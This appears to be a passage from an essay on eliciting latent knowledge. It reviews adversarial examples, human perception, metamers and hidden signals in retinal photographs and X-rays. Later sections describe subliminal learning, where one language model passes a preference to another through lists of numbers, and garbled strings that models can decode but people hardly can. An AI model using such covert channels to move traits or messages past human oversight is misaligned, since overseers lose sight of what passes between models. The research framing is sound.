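Christiano and colleagues offer informal criteria for deciding whether a model knew that a different answer was better. They do not regard any of these as necessary for knowledge, and they allow that a model could meet all of them without really knowing. But if a model clearly meets all of them and still gives the worse answer, they count this as compelling evidence that the training method is inadequate.

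Several of the criteria concern the question. It must be unambiguously about something in the world, such as where the diamond is, and people must roughly understand how that thing affects what they observe. The model must also understand how people talk about it. The criteria that matter most here concern the model's computation:

- Some feature of the computation is "robustly correlated" with the fact in question.
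- That correlation is causally responsible for the model's lower error.
- On the particular input, the same feature makes the model do better than it would if the other answer were true.

A classifier may use a faint pattern to recognise cats. If "robustly" refers to ordinary variation, the pattern must correlate with cats across new photographs, and the best evidence indicates that some such patterns do. Networks trained on systematically relabelled pictures did well above chance, even on a test set that other researchers had collected separately. It is less certain that the correlation reduces error, because a network might learn the pattern but hardly use it. Mouton and colleagues' estimate for medical images suggests that such patterns do help reduce error.

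A correlation can also be ordinary but shallow. Engstrom and colleagues mention a network that labels green pictures "frog" because frogs often sit on green backgrounds. The green is real and predicts frogs in that collection of pictures, but it would mislead the network in a collection of toy frogs on carpets. Whether a feature is reliable therefore depends on how much variation counts as ordinary, even when nobody is attacking the network.

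If "robustly" means that the correlation has to hold even when an adversary perturbs the input, every non-robust feature fails by definition. The table applies both readings to the accounts above.

| What a small change alters | Correlated under ordinary variation? | Correlated under attack? |
|---|---|---|
| A quirk of one network (Nakkiran) | No | No |
| A faint pattern that goes with the class (Ilyas) | Yes | No |
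| A small part of something visible (Springer) | Yes | No, though the whole may be |
| Traces of many unrelated features (superposition) | Yes for each stored feature, no for the interference | Not reliably, once the traces add up |
| A by-product of processing (Buckner) | Yes, while the processing stays the same | Depends on the artefact |

The adversarial reading is too strict to be a general test of knowledge. Someone can make a thermometer read wrong by holding a match to it, but people who read it on an ordinary morning still learn how cold it is. Visible features would also fail the test if the adversary had enough freedom, since a thief can replace the diamond with a glass copy of the same shape. The test would need a limit on the allowed changes, and whether a feature counted as knowledge would then depend on that limit.

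The ordinary reading has the opposite problem in the vault, where a planner searches through enormous numbers of plans and may settle on one of the rare plans that break a correlation which holds almost everywhere else. ARC's last criterion deals with this because it applies to the particular input. A classifier that uses a faint pattern to correctly label an ordinary photograph of a cat meets that criterion, which is a good reason to count the pattern as part of what the classifier knows about the photograph. When an attacker adds the same pattern to a picture of a dog, the pattern makes the classifier do worse, so it gives the classifier no knowledge of the dog for a reporter to reveal, although other features in the network might.

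## Are the features foreign to people or only hard to see?

A classifier can learn something about a photograph from a pattern that people miss. The classifier may have a concept that people lack, or people may have the concept but be unable to see the pattern, because the eye loses detail that a network receives as exact numbers. In the second case, adversarial examples reflect a difference in sensory machinery, which would probably be easier to fix than a missing concept. Engineers could blur a network's input as the eye does, or people could use instruments that magnify faint patterns.

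If people and the predictor differ only in their senses, the translation does not get longer, as in the example of the infrared pictures, and better instruments would improve the owners' labels. If their concepts differ, magnifying the evidence may not help, because a person could see every detail the predictor uses without knowing what the details mean together. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* similarly separates superficial failures from deep differences in capacity. Being unable to read small print without glasses is a superficial failure, because the person still knows the language.

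*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) defends the sensory explanation for the smallest changes, such as the one that makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. These changes are often too small to change how a monitor displays any pixel, so people couldn't see them whatever concepts they had.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, doubt that eyesight is the main explanation. They point out that networks also make mistakes after changes to an object's colour or pose that people can easily see. They add that a single method can produce some pictures whose machine label people can guess and others whose label they can't. They see no reason to think that only the second group depends on invisible detail. These are good reasons to think that networks and people differ in more than eyesight, but both concern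 visible patterns, so they don't explain the panda example.

Buckner mentions a possibility between the two, that people might be unable to grasp a fine pattern spread across a whole picture even if their eyes could detect it. In the artificial task with 10,000 weak inputs, for example, a person could read every number and still not notice that their average gives the label.

### Guessing the machine's answer

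Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments. In most, participants saw pictures that a network had misclassified and guessed which label it had given. Some were "fooling" images, abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Others were altered digits, photographs with a small disturbance in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures. In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label for an abstract pattern and a random label, and 98% picked the machine's label more often than chance.

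That figure counts a person who is slightly better than chance the same as one who is always right. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that blindfolded participants would have scored 45% by Zhou and Firestone's method in the experiment with 48 labels. They recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which a person and the network agreed. The last column below corrects for guessing with the formula (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

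| What people had to do | Agreement | Chance | Beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern: machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Abstract pattern: machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Abstract pattern: one of 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Match a label to one of eight pictures resembling television static | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Altered digit: one of nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% | 6% |
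| Photograph with a disturbed corner: machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% | 47% |
| Object with a misleading texture: machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% | 19% |

People can evidently tell something about the network's answer, but they may not be using the same features as the network. One pattern, which a network labelled "volcano", contains a fluorescent orange curve. A person might choose "volcano" over "bagel" because of the colour, but the colour would fit a table lamp just as well. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the patterns and four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, 100 people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. Another 100 people chose among labels that all fitted some obvious feature of the pattern, such as "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and "volcano", and they agreed 28.5% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.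 The network chose from 1,000 labels and was more than 99% confident in its answer.

The researchers picked the competing labels by eye to make the task hard. The result shows that the cues people used narrowed the choice to a group of labels, while the network picked one, so people and networks may still share some cues. People also did no better on patterns that many networks classify alike. In a further experiment with competing labels, two networks chosen at random gave a pattern the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time. All these patterns were visible, so weak eyesight is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

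People and classifiers may disagree partly because of the task. Zhou and Firestone note that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier can't express this difference because it has to give every picture one of its labels.

### Changes that shift what people see

People in a guessing game can reason about the answer, so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested more directly whether adversarial changes affect perception. They showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by masking patterns, and asked them to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". They designed the changes to fool ten networks at once, and gave each network an extra first layer that imitated how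 the eye blurs whatever is away from the centre of gaze. The changes were large enough to notice, at up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps.

Any disturbance can make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested each change upside down. The flipped changes were just as large but hardly ever fooled a network. People made more mistakes with the unflipped changes than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) re-reports this experiment and puts the rise in the error rate at between 4 and 9 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval), or 0.66 standard deviations.

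In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog". More than half the time, they chose the label the picture had been altered towards, which is hard to explain if the change only hid part of the picture.

With unlimited time, people generally saw the original animal. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, 50 people made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the flipped controls. The researchers accept that such large changes may have covered important parts of the animal and that this could explain some of the original effect.

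Their main experiments therefore used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, and no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, with 389 people, one version of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other trials, a truck. A person who simply preferred the sharper or less distorted version would choose the same one for both questions, so such a preference can't explain people consistently choosing the version altered towards the class they were asked about. Two related experiments had 396 and 389 participants.

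In all three experiments, people's choices leaned in the direction the networks predicted, even with changes of only 2 steps, where the effect was about 0.2 standard deviations. In the experiment with two target labels, people gave the predicted answer 52% of the time, while a network not used to design the changes gave it 85.3% of the time. If we treat each answer as either a response to the change or a coin toss, people responded to the change on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

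This is good evidence of a shared sensitivity, though the sensitivity is very weak. The changes had to fool several networks at once, so they probably contained few of the single-network quirks that Nakkiran's attack exploits. The result may not extend to adversarial examples based on those quirks.

Another of their experiments compared changes made with convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbourhoods, and with self-attention networks, which can compare distant parts directly. The self-attention changes followed the edges in the photographs more closely, and 396 people clearly preferred them when asked which version looked more like the target (a difference of 0.91 standard deviations). People may therefore be responding mainly to the part of a change that alters visible outlines. Suppose a change towards "cat" adds both faint whisker-like lines and a pattern resembling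 static. A person could respond to the lines and a network to the static, and both would choose "cat". To find out whether they use the same feature, researchers would have to separate the parts of the change and test each one.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced much larger effects by designing the changes with adversarially trained networks. They showed 119 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. The changes had a total size of up to 30, by the same measure as in the 2013 experiments. A change of size 30, spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values, shifts each value by about 20 brightness steps. The typical distance between two photographs in the collection is much larger, at 130, and random noise of size 30 doesn't stop people from recognising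 objects.

At this limit, changes intended only to disrupt recognition made people choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. Changes aimed at a particular category made people choose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference to the disruption. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target category had no such effect within the same limit, and neither did changes designed with an ordinary network. It took about twice as large a change to disrupt people's recognition as much as that of the adversarially trained networks.

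People's categories can therefore also change abruptly within a short distance of an ordinary photograph. But it isn't clear that people are making a mistake when this happens. If a change gives a dog the visible features of a bird, "bird" may be a reasonable description of the new picture. Changes of the same size designed with ordinary networks hardly affected people, which is also evidence against a close match between those networks' features and ours. Veerabadran and colleagues could detect a small effect from ordinary networks' changes partly because both of their pictures showed the same main object, so people couldn't use that object to choose between them.

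### Pictures that only a network recognises

Adversarial examples reveal differences that affect a network but not people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the reverse in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They used metamers, which are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. For instance, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light.

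Feather and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it until one layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a natural picture. If *a*(*x*) is the list of values in that layer for the picture *x*, the procedure looks for an input *x*′ that minimises

‖*a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*)‖ / ‖*a*(*x*)‖.

Each layer in these networks depends only on the layers before it, so once one layer matches, all later layers match too. The network therefore gives both inputs the same label. Feather and colleagues then asked people to put the result into one of 16 categories. Each vision experiment had 20 to 23 participants.

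Metamers matched at early layers looked much like the original pictures. Those matched at late layers often looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell close to the 6% expected from guessing. This happened with all ten networks in the first two experiments. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained to rely less on texture. The same happened with two networks that recognise speech, whose late metamers sounded like noise.

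These results add to what adversarial examples can show, because a robust network can still ignore any amount of its input. A network that answers "cat" to every input would be perfectly robust for cats, since no attacker could change its answer, but it would also call static a cat. Salvatore and colleagues found something similar when they searched for images that networks confidently put in a class. The metamer test is stricter because it matches thousands of internal values, not just the final answer.

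Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural pictures. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness did not reliably predict how recognisable the metamers were (the correlation was 0.31, not statistically significant). Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks about equally well, and people recognised one version's metamers much better than the other's.

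The limits of human eyesight cannot easily explain why people fail to recognise these pictures. Other networks receive the exact pixel values, including any trace of a cat too faint for people to see, and they also generally failed to recognise metamers made from an ordinary network's late layers. Across many networks and layers, the metamers that people recognised best were also the ones that other networks recognised best.

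The same finding counts against treating metamers as evidence of an alien concept that networks share. If ordinary networks shared an unfamiliar concept of "cat", one network's metamers should look like cats to the others. The metamers seem to reflect what each network happened to ignore because its training gave it no reason not to. Feather and colleagues cannot rule out that people each have similar blind spots of their own, since nobody can measure a brain's responses finely enough to repeat the procedure. They doubt such blind spots are unavoidable, because changes to training and design reduced them in networks. Another method, *MAME*, uses feedback from human observers to search for metamers.

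Metamers also limit what a reporter can find out. If a layer has the same values for a photograph of a cat and for static, a reporter that reads only that layer has to give the same answer about both. No translation of that layer could recover the difference, although a reporter that also reads an earlier layer might find it.

### A difference of degree or of concept

If people and networks differed mainly because the eye blurs images, changes designed with networks that imitate this blurring should affect people more. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that they do, after comparing versions of a single cat picture. Veerabadran and colleagues ran larger experiments and could not detect a reliably strong benefit from the blurring layer. This is only modest evidence against the sensory explanation, because the layer imitates just part of what the eye does.

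Studies of the brain also suggest that more than the eye is involved. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional neural networks* describes networks trained to classify pictures while also matching activity in a region of the human visual system. Networks guided by regions further along the path from the eye resisted attacks better. According to the title, this advantage is separate from how much a network relies on fine or coarse detail. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, examined which individual pictures people and networks find difficult. As the title states, the differences arise early, and not only after further processing in the brain, as one hypothesis held. "Early" refers here to the time course of recognition, so the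 finding doesn't place the difference in the eye.

Other work, including *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), supports Feather and colleagues' conclusion that resistance to attack is different from having human-like categories. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* measured how closely the internal quantities behind two systems' decisions vary together, comparing nine adversarially trained networks with one another and with the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Networks trained in similar ways scored 0.69 with each other but only 0.27 with the monkeys, slightly less than ordinary networks did.

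The small effects on people are easiest to explain as a difference of degree, in which networks give a lot of weight to patterns that barely influence us. Metamers show a difference in kind, since networks treat some pictures as equivalent that people see as completely different. But two systems can ignore different things and still share a concept, as colour-blind people and people with normal colour vision share the concept of a traffic light.

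A pattern would be better evidence of a foreign concept if many networks used it successfully and people could not learn to use it, even after practicing with an enlarged version. These experiments gave people little chance to learn. Zhou and Firestone found that people improved over eight trials with the static-like pictures, but the same eight pictures stayed on the screen throughout, so participants could have improved by ruling out those they had already chosen. Medical signals that experts miss would be a harder test because experts have had years of practice.

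## Do models use real signals that people cannot see?

Someone has to construct an adversarial example, but the vault's predictor would mostly work from ordinary camera pictures. It therefore matters more for ELK whether networks find information in unaltered data that people miss even after years of practice. There are clear examples in medical imaging and two more in language models, where text that looks like noise has a specific effect on a model. In each case, the model may have a concept that people lack, or it may only be using an unfamiliar method to reach a conclusion people already understand.

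### Sex in photographs of the retina

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. They tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a British health study, and on 999 patients of EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. The networks told men from women with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97 in both groups. This means that a randomly chosen man would get a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the UK Biobank group, the networks also estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years for guessing the average age every time.

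Nobody had expected these retinal photographs to reveal a person's sex. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, a later study, notes that clinicians know of no distinct differences between male and female retinas.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the finding. Later studies found the signal, but it was weaker. In the automated study, clinicians who wrote no code trained a network on 84,743 UK Biobank photographs and got an AUC of 0.93. Its accuracy was 86.5% on other UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% on 252 from an eye hospital. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, used 135,667 photographs from a mixed group of patients and got an AUC of 0.80. With three-dimensional scans of the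 retina they got 0.90. The signal is evidently real, but how well a network detects it depends a good deal on the patients and the imaging equipment.

It is less clear what the networks use. Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that mark the parts of a picture that matter most to a prediction, and asked ophthalmologists to examine 100 of the resulting maps without telling them what each network was predicting. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc. This evidence is indirect, because the maps show what the smaller, less accurate networks relied on. The automated study points instead to the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision. In the hospital photographs, accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with a diseased fovea, though disease could also have changed other parts of the picture. Even a correct map would show only which part of the picture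 a network relies on, and not, for example, how men's optic discs differ from women's.

Ophthalmologists already have terms for part of the difference between the sexes in these photographs. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, report that in earlier work they could distinguish the sexes by known, measurable properties of the photographs. They then followed 109 schoolchildren to see how such differences develop. One property they measured was tessellation, the degree to which deeper blood vessels show through the retina. An ophthalmologist could use a measurement like this without being able to judge it by eye, much as a doctor uses a thermometer.

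These measurements don't show whether the networks use the same properties, or whether people could learn to see the difference unaided. Learning to see it would take training, as when researchers taught chess grandmasters ideas found inside a chess program. Even if people could not learn to use the cue, they would still understand the network's conclusion, which is "male" or "female".

### Self-reported race in X-rays

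Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, found a signal that is harder to explain. They trained networks to predict from chest X-rays whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White, which radiologists cannot do. The AUCs were between 0.96 and 0.99 on three large collections of X-rays, and still between 0.89 and 0.98 when the researchers tested each network on the other two collections. The work appeared in a journal the following year as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022).

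Banerjee and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. The networks also worked about equally well for patients of different ages and for patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Hospitals might use different machines or settings for different patients, but in two of the collections every patient went to the same place and had the same procedure. The researchers think these factors alone cannot account for the result, but allow that many small cues might add up.

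Next they damaged the images. In some tests they trained the network on damaged images, and in others they trained it on intact images and then tested it on damaged ones. The table gives the results for one of the collections.

| Change to the X-rays | Did the network train on changed images? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.97–0.98 |
| Resolution reduced to 160 by 160 pixels | Yes | Above 0.95 |
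| Brightest areas, such as bone, flattened | Yes | 0.96 (Black patients) |
| One ninth of the image blacked out | Yes | 0.90–0.91 (White patients) |
| Only one ninth of the image kept | Yes | 0.60–0.88 (White patients) |
| Random noise added | No | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurring | No | 0.64–0.72 |

Banerjee and colleagues also filtered the images. Networks trained on only the coarse structure predicted race well until the blurring became obvious. When only the fine detail was kept, even radiologists could no longer recognize the pictures as X-rays, but networks trained on them still predicted race well. The predictions therefore don't depend on one region of the image or one level of detail, and the researchers could not isolate what the networks used.

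Retraining a network on damaged images shows that the images still contain information about race, but not that any one feature survived, because the network may have learned to use a different one. The noise test is more informative about a single network's features, because it used a network that had never seen noisy X-rays. That network still did much better than guessing. The noise had a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of about 0.32). If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a typical change was about 80 of the 255 brightness steps, or ten times the limit in several of the adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10.

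These results don't show that the features are robust in the formal sense, because random noise is a much weaker test than a change chosen to fool the network, as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits. An attacker might still fool these networks with a very small change. But the X-ray results show that a signal can withstand a lot of damage and still be invisible to experts. So when people miss a pattern, we can't infer that it is fragile, or that they would notice it if it were sturdier.

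Banerjee and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal category, and rely on patients' own reports of their race. Race defined this way does not have to correspond to any single physical property. A network might infer it from dozens of weak cues that radiologists have no names for, and the patient could still confirm the network's conclusion.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

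In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one language model acquires a trait from another through text that seems unrelated to it. They gave a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love cats", then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest.

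Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model answered "cat" 3.1% of the time. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction gave that answer 2.9% of the time, and one trained on the cat-loving teacher's numbers gave it 91.1% of the time.

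A smaller version shows why the two models' starting weights matter. A network for handwritten digits has ten outputs, one for each digit, and a few extra outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten. The student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on pictures of random noise. In Li, Ying and colleagues' version, a student that started from the same weights as the teacher classified 75% of real digits correctly without having trained on any, compared with 9.5% for a student that started from different weights, which is about the same as guessing.

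The mathematical explanation is easiest to follow for a single small training step. Let *g* be the gradient of the teacher's error on the digits at the shared starting weights, which is the direction that increases the error fastest. The teacher moves its weights by −η*g*, where η is a small number. Let *J* be the matrix that records how much each extra output responds to each weight. The teacher's step then changes its extra outputs by about −η*Jg*. The student starts from the old outputs and adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference, which moves them by −αη*J*ᵀ*Jg*, where α is the size of the student's step. The effect on the student's own error on the digits is approximately

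*g* · (−αη*J*ᵀ*Jg*) = −αη‖*Jg*‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the student's error on digits either falls or stays the same. If the student starts from different weights, its *g* and *J* differ from the teacher's. The result is then no longer a squared length, so the error may rise or fall.

Real training takes many steps, and the argument guarantees a result only for the first. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tracked 100 students throughout training. On 78% of steps, the direction that helped a student match the extra outputs also slightly helped it classify digits. The directions for the two tasks were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction), but the small gains added up to an average accuracy of 55%. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each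 step that helped with digits, the students matched the extra outputs as well as before, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

### How far the hidden signal travels

A language model can sometimes pick up a preference from numbers written by a teacher model that started from different weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small models whose training histories they could compare. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students trained on the teacher's numbers ended up favouring its animal more than any control student did. The median rise in the probability of naming that animal was 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different weights and seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students favoured the animal more than every control student did, and the median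 rise was 0.8 points. A few gained much more, one by 61 points.

The difference disappeared when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from a list of numbers. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, and when Tang and colleagues left these out of the training signal, the student picked up much less of the preference.

Skills can also pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model trained on a teacher model's answers to unrelated instructions became better at counting letters. In the more successful set-up, it reached 59.8% accuracy, 32.5 percentage points above the original model. A student from a different model family did not improve when trained on such answers, although training directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

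Researchers have disagreed about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common training method that restricts changes to a model's weights. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate levels of restriction and disappeared when all the weights could change freely. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found no such peak after tuning the learning rate for each level. The tightest restriction gave the strongest effect, with 87% of answers naming the cat, compared with 3% without restriction. With far more data, the effect appeared even without restriction. Tang and colleagues also found it without LoRA, so LoRA strengthens the effect but isn't its cause.

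Another finding by Nief and colleagues still suggests that the effect is fragile. A student model trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that instruction was present and in 12.9% when they removed it, compared with 8.9% for the original model. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) also describes earlier work as finding the effect only within a narrow range of training set-ups.

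### What the numbers contain

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation than the student reading a language that people do not know. They measured the average difference between the teacher's internal values with and without the instruction to love cats. Adding this difference to the original model's internal values made that model favour cats without any instruction. Removing it from the teacher while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. The student's internal values had shifted in almost the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of its new preference.

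On this account, a single direction inside the teacher model makes it talk about cats and, by an accident of that model's weights, also slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce. A student learns to imitate those numbers by shifting in the same direction, so it also acquires the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues could not make a model favour an animal by adding a direction, the preference for that animal also failed to pass to a student through the numbers.

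The cue may be simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in one family of models. They produced only 5–36% in another, so the order of the numbers or their fit with the question must matter there too. Anyone could count the numbers, but knowing about elephants would not explain why a model that loves them produces a particular number more often.

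The lists therefore differ from the faint patterns in photographs, which networks of several designs could use to classify real cats and dogs. A list of numbers contains information about the model that wrote it, not about cats, and that information mostly affects close relatives of the model. The student acquires an ordinary preference, which it can state in plain English when asked. People miss the signal because they don't share the model's weights, and a new concept would not help them see it.

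### Strings that several models can use

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for text that seems garbled to people but that language models can use. They began with an English sentence *S*, shuffled its words and inserted exclamation marks. They then replaced fragments of the string one at a time, looking for the string *x* that maximised

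Σ log *P*(*S* | *x*),

where *P*(*S* | *x*) is the probability that a model, asked to turn *x* back into natural language, produces the original sentence. The sum is over the models taking part in the search and the ways of wording the request. Including more than one model made it less likely that the result would depend on the quirks of just one.

They gave the finished strings to models that had not been used in the search and asked them questions in ordinary English. One set was about invented facts that no model could have learned beforehand, and the other was simple arithmetic. The table gives the average accuracy of five such models, including GPT-4o.

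| Form of the text | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled, with characters inserted | 54% | 27% |
| After the search | 80% | 54% |

The search clearly added something the models could use, since they did much better with these strings than with shuffled words. But the strings are easier to understand than they look. One began as a sentence saying that the stock price of a company called GoldMine had increased by 20% last week. The finished string is mixed with fragments of code and German, but it still contains "stock", "price", "20%", "week" and the company's name. A patient reader could recover most of the message, though not whether the price had gone up or down.

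The models seem to do much the same. When Duan and colleagues deleted fragments one at a time, the most important ones usually came from the original sentence. The models' internal values also suggested that the models were partly putting the words back in order. When the researchers barred the original words from the search, the resulting strings were much less effective.

They also trained models on 1,000 instructions in this garbled form, paired with ordinary answers. On a broad test, the largest model scored 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after training on readable instructions and 62.7% after training on random ones. A smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, scored 60.5% with either garbled or readable instructions and 58.2% with no instructions, so much of what it learned must have come from the answers.

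The experiment shows that models can recover familiar statements from text that people find very hard to read. It could not have revealed a meaning that English cannot express, because the search keeps only strings that models can turn back into the original English.

### Untranslatable cues and untranslatable conclusions

A cue that a model detects, or a conclusion it infers from that cue, is untranslatable if nobody can express it in human terms. A direct translator has to report conclusions that answer human questions, but under narrow elicitation it may leave the cues unexplained.

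Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, without giving it the patients' race. They then replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to predict race, which gave AUCs between 0.80 and 0.86. Like the linear classifiers in Been Kim's method, the new layer is a very short translation. It was less accurate than a network trained to predict race from the start, perhaps because the disease network had kept only part of the information. It still predicted race fairly well, even though nobody could say what in the X-rays it depended on.

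The researchers trained that layer on each patient's self-reported race. If radiologists had labelled the patients by looking at the X-rays, most of the labels would have been guesses, and the new layer would have learned from them. When a model uses a cue that people can't see, its answers are therefore harder to check unless people have another way to find out the truth, which the vault's owners may not have.

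Poplin and colleagues' work also suggests what an untranslatable conclusion might look like. They trained a network to predict from a retinal photograph whether a person would have a heart attack or similar event within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator. Suppose such a network sorted people into groups that predicted heart attacks well but matched no known medical category. Doctors might never understand the groups, but a reporter could still use the familiar idea of risk to tell them how likely a patient was to have a heart attack. The groups would be a problem for ELK only if the answer to some clear human question depended on them in a very complicated way.

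None of these studies could have found such a case, because the researchers started with a human category (sex, race, a favourite animal or an English sentence) and tested whether a model could reach it. Their results show that an unfamiliar cue can lead to a familiar conclusion, but they are little evidence of how often models draw conclusions that people have no words for.

An untranslatable cue can still be dangerous. Banerjee and colleagues worry that a diagnostic network might use race and misdiagnose Black patients as a result, and that radiologists looking at the same X-rays could not notice. A hospital would want to ask whether a patient's race had affected a diagnosis. That question uses only familiar concepts, but a radiologist could not check the answer by looking at the X-ray.

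## Do such features make an honest translator harder to learn?

A radiologist cannot tell by looking at an X-ray whether a network used the patient's race, so a reporter's answer about it is hard to check, though not necessarily hard to translate. Hidden cues can make a direct translator harder to learn, mainly because of how the predictor organises them rather than because people fail to see them.

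### A thousand faint cues

In this example, which is the author's own but resembles the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues with its one strong input and many weak ones, a diamond is equally likely to be in the vault or missing. In every training case, the camera picture correctly shows whether the diamond is there. The picture also contains a thousand faint cues, such as slight differences in brightness on the far wall from light the diamond scatters. Each cue independently points to the right answer 55% of the time, and nobody looking at the picture notices them.

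A single cue is nearly useless, but the majority of the 1,000 is very reliable. On average 550 cues point the right way, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 15.7. The majority is wrong only when the count falls more than three standard deviations below that average. This happens in about 7 cases in 10,000, and the cues split evenly in fewer than 2 more. But an attacker can easily overturn the majority. In a typical case, reversing 51 of the correct cues, about 5% of the total, leaves 499 right and 501 wrong.

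Now a thief steals the diamond from behind a screen that shows a film of it. The picture still shows a diamond, but the screen does not cover the far wall, so most of the cues point to "absent". If the predictor uses the cues, it has the information the owners want.

To compare reporters, suppose that the predictor has a million internal variables, including one for each cue and one for whether the picture shows a diamond. Specifying one variable out of a million takes about 20 bits. Specifying a set of a thousand takes about 11,400 bits, plus another thousand bits to record which way each cue points.

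| Reporter | Length | Errors in training | Errors when a screen hides a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the picture | 20 bits | None | Every time |
| Counts the cues itself | 12,400 bits | 7 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 |
| Reads a total that the predictor has already computed | 20 bits | 7 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 |

The last column assumes that the thief leaves the cues alone. The two reporters that use the cues give identical answers, but one is about 600 times as long as the other because it has to add up the cues itself. The shorter one reads a single variable in which the predictor has already added them up. This difference in length doesn't depend on whether people can see the cues. A reporter that had to count a thousand visible scratches would need just as long a list.

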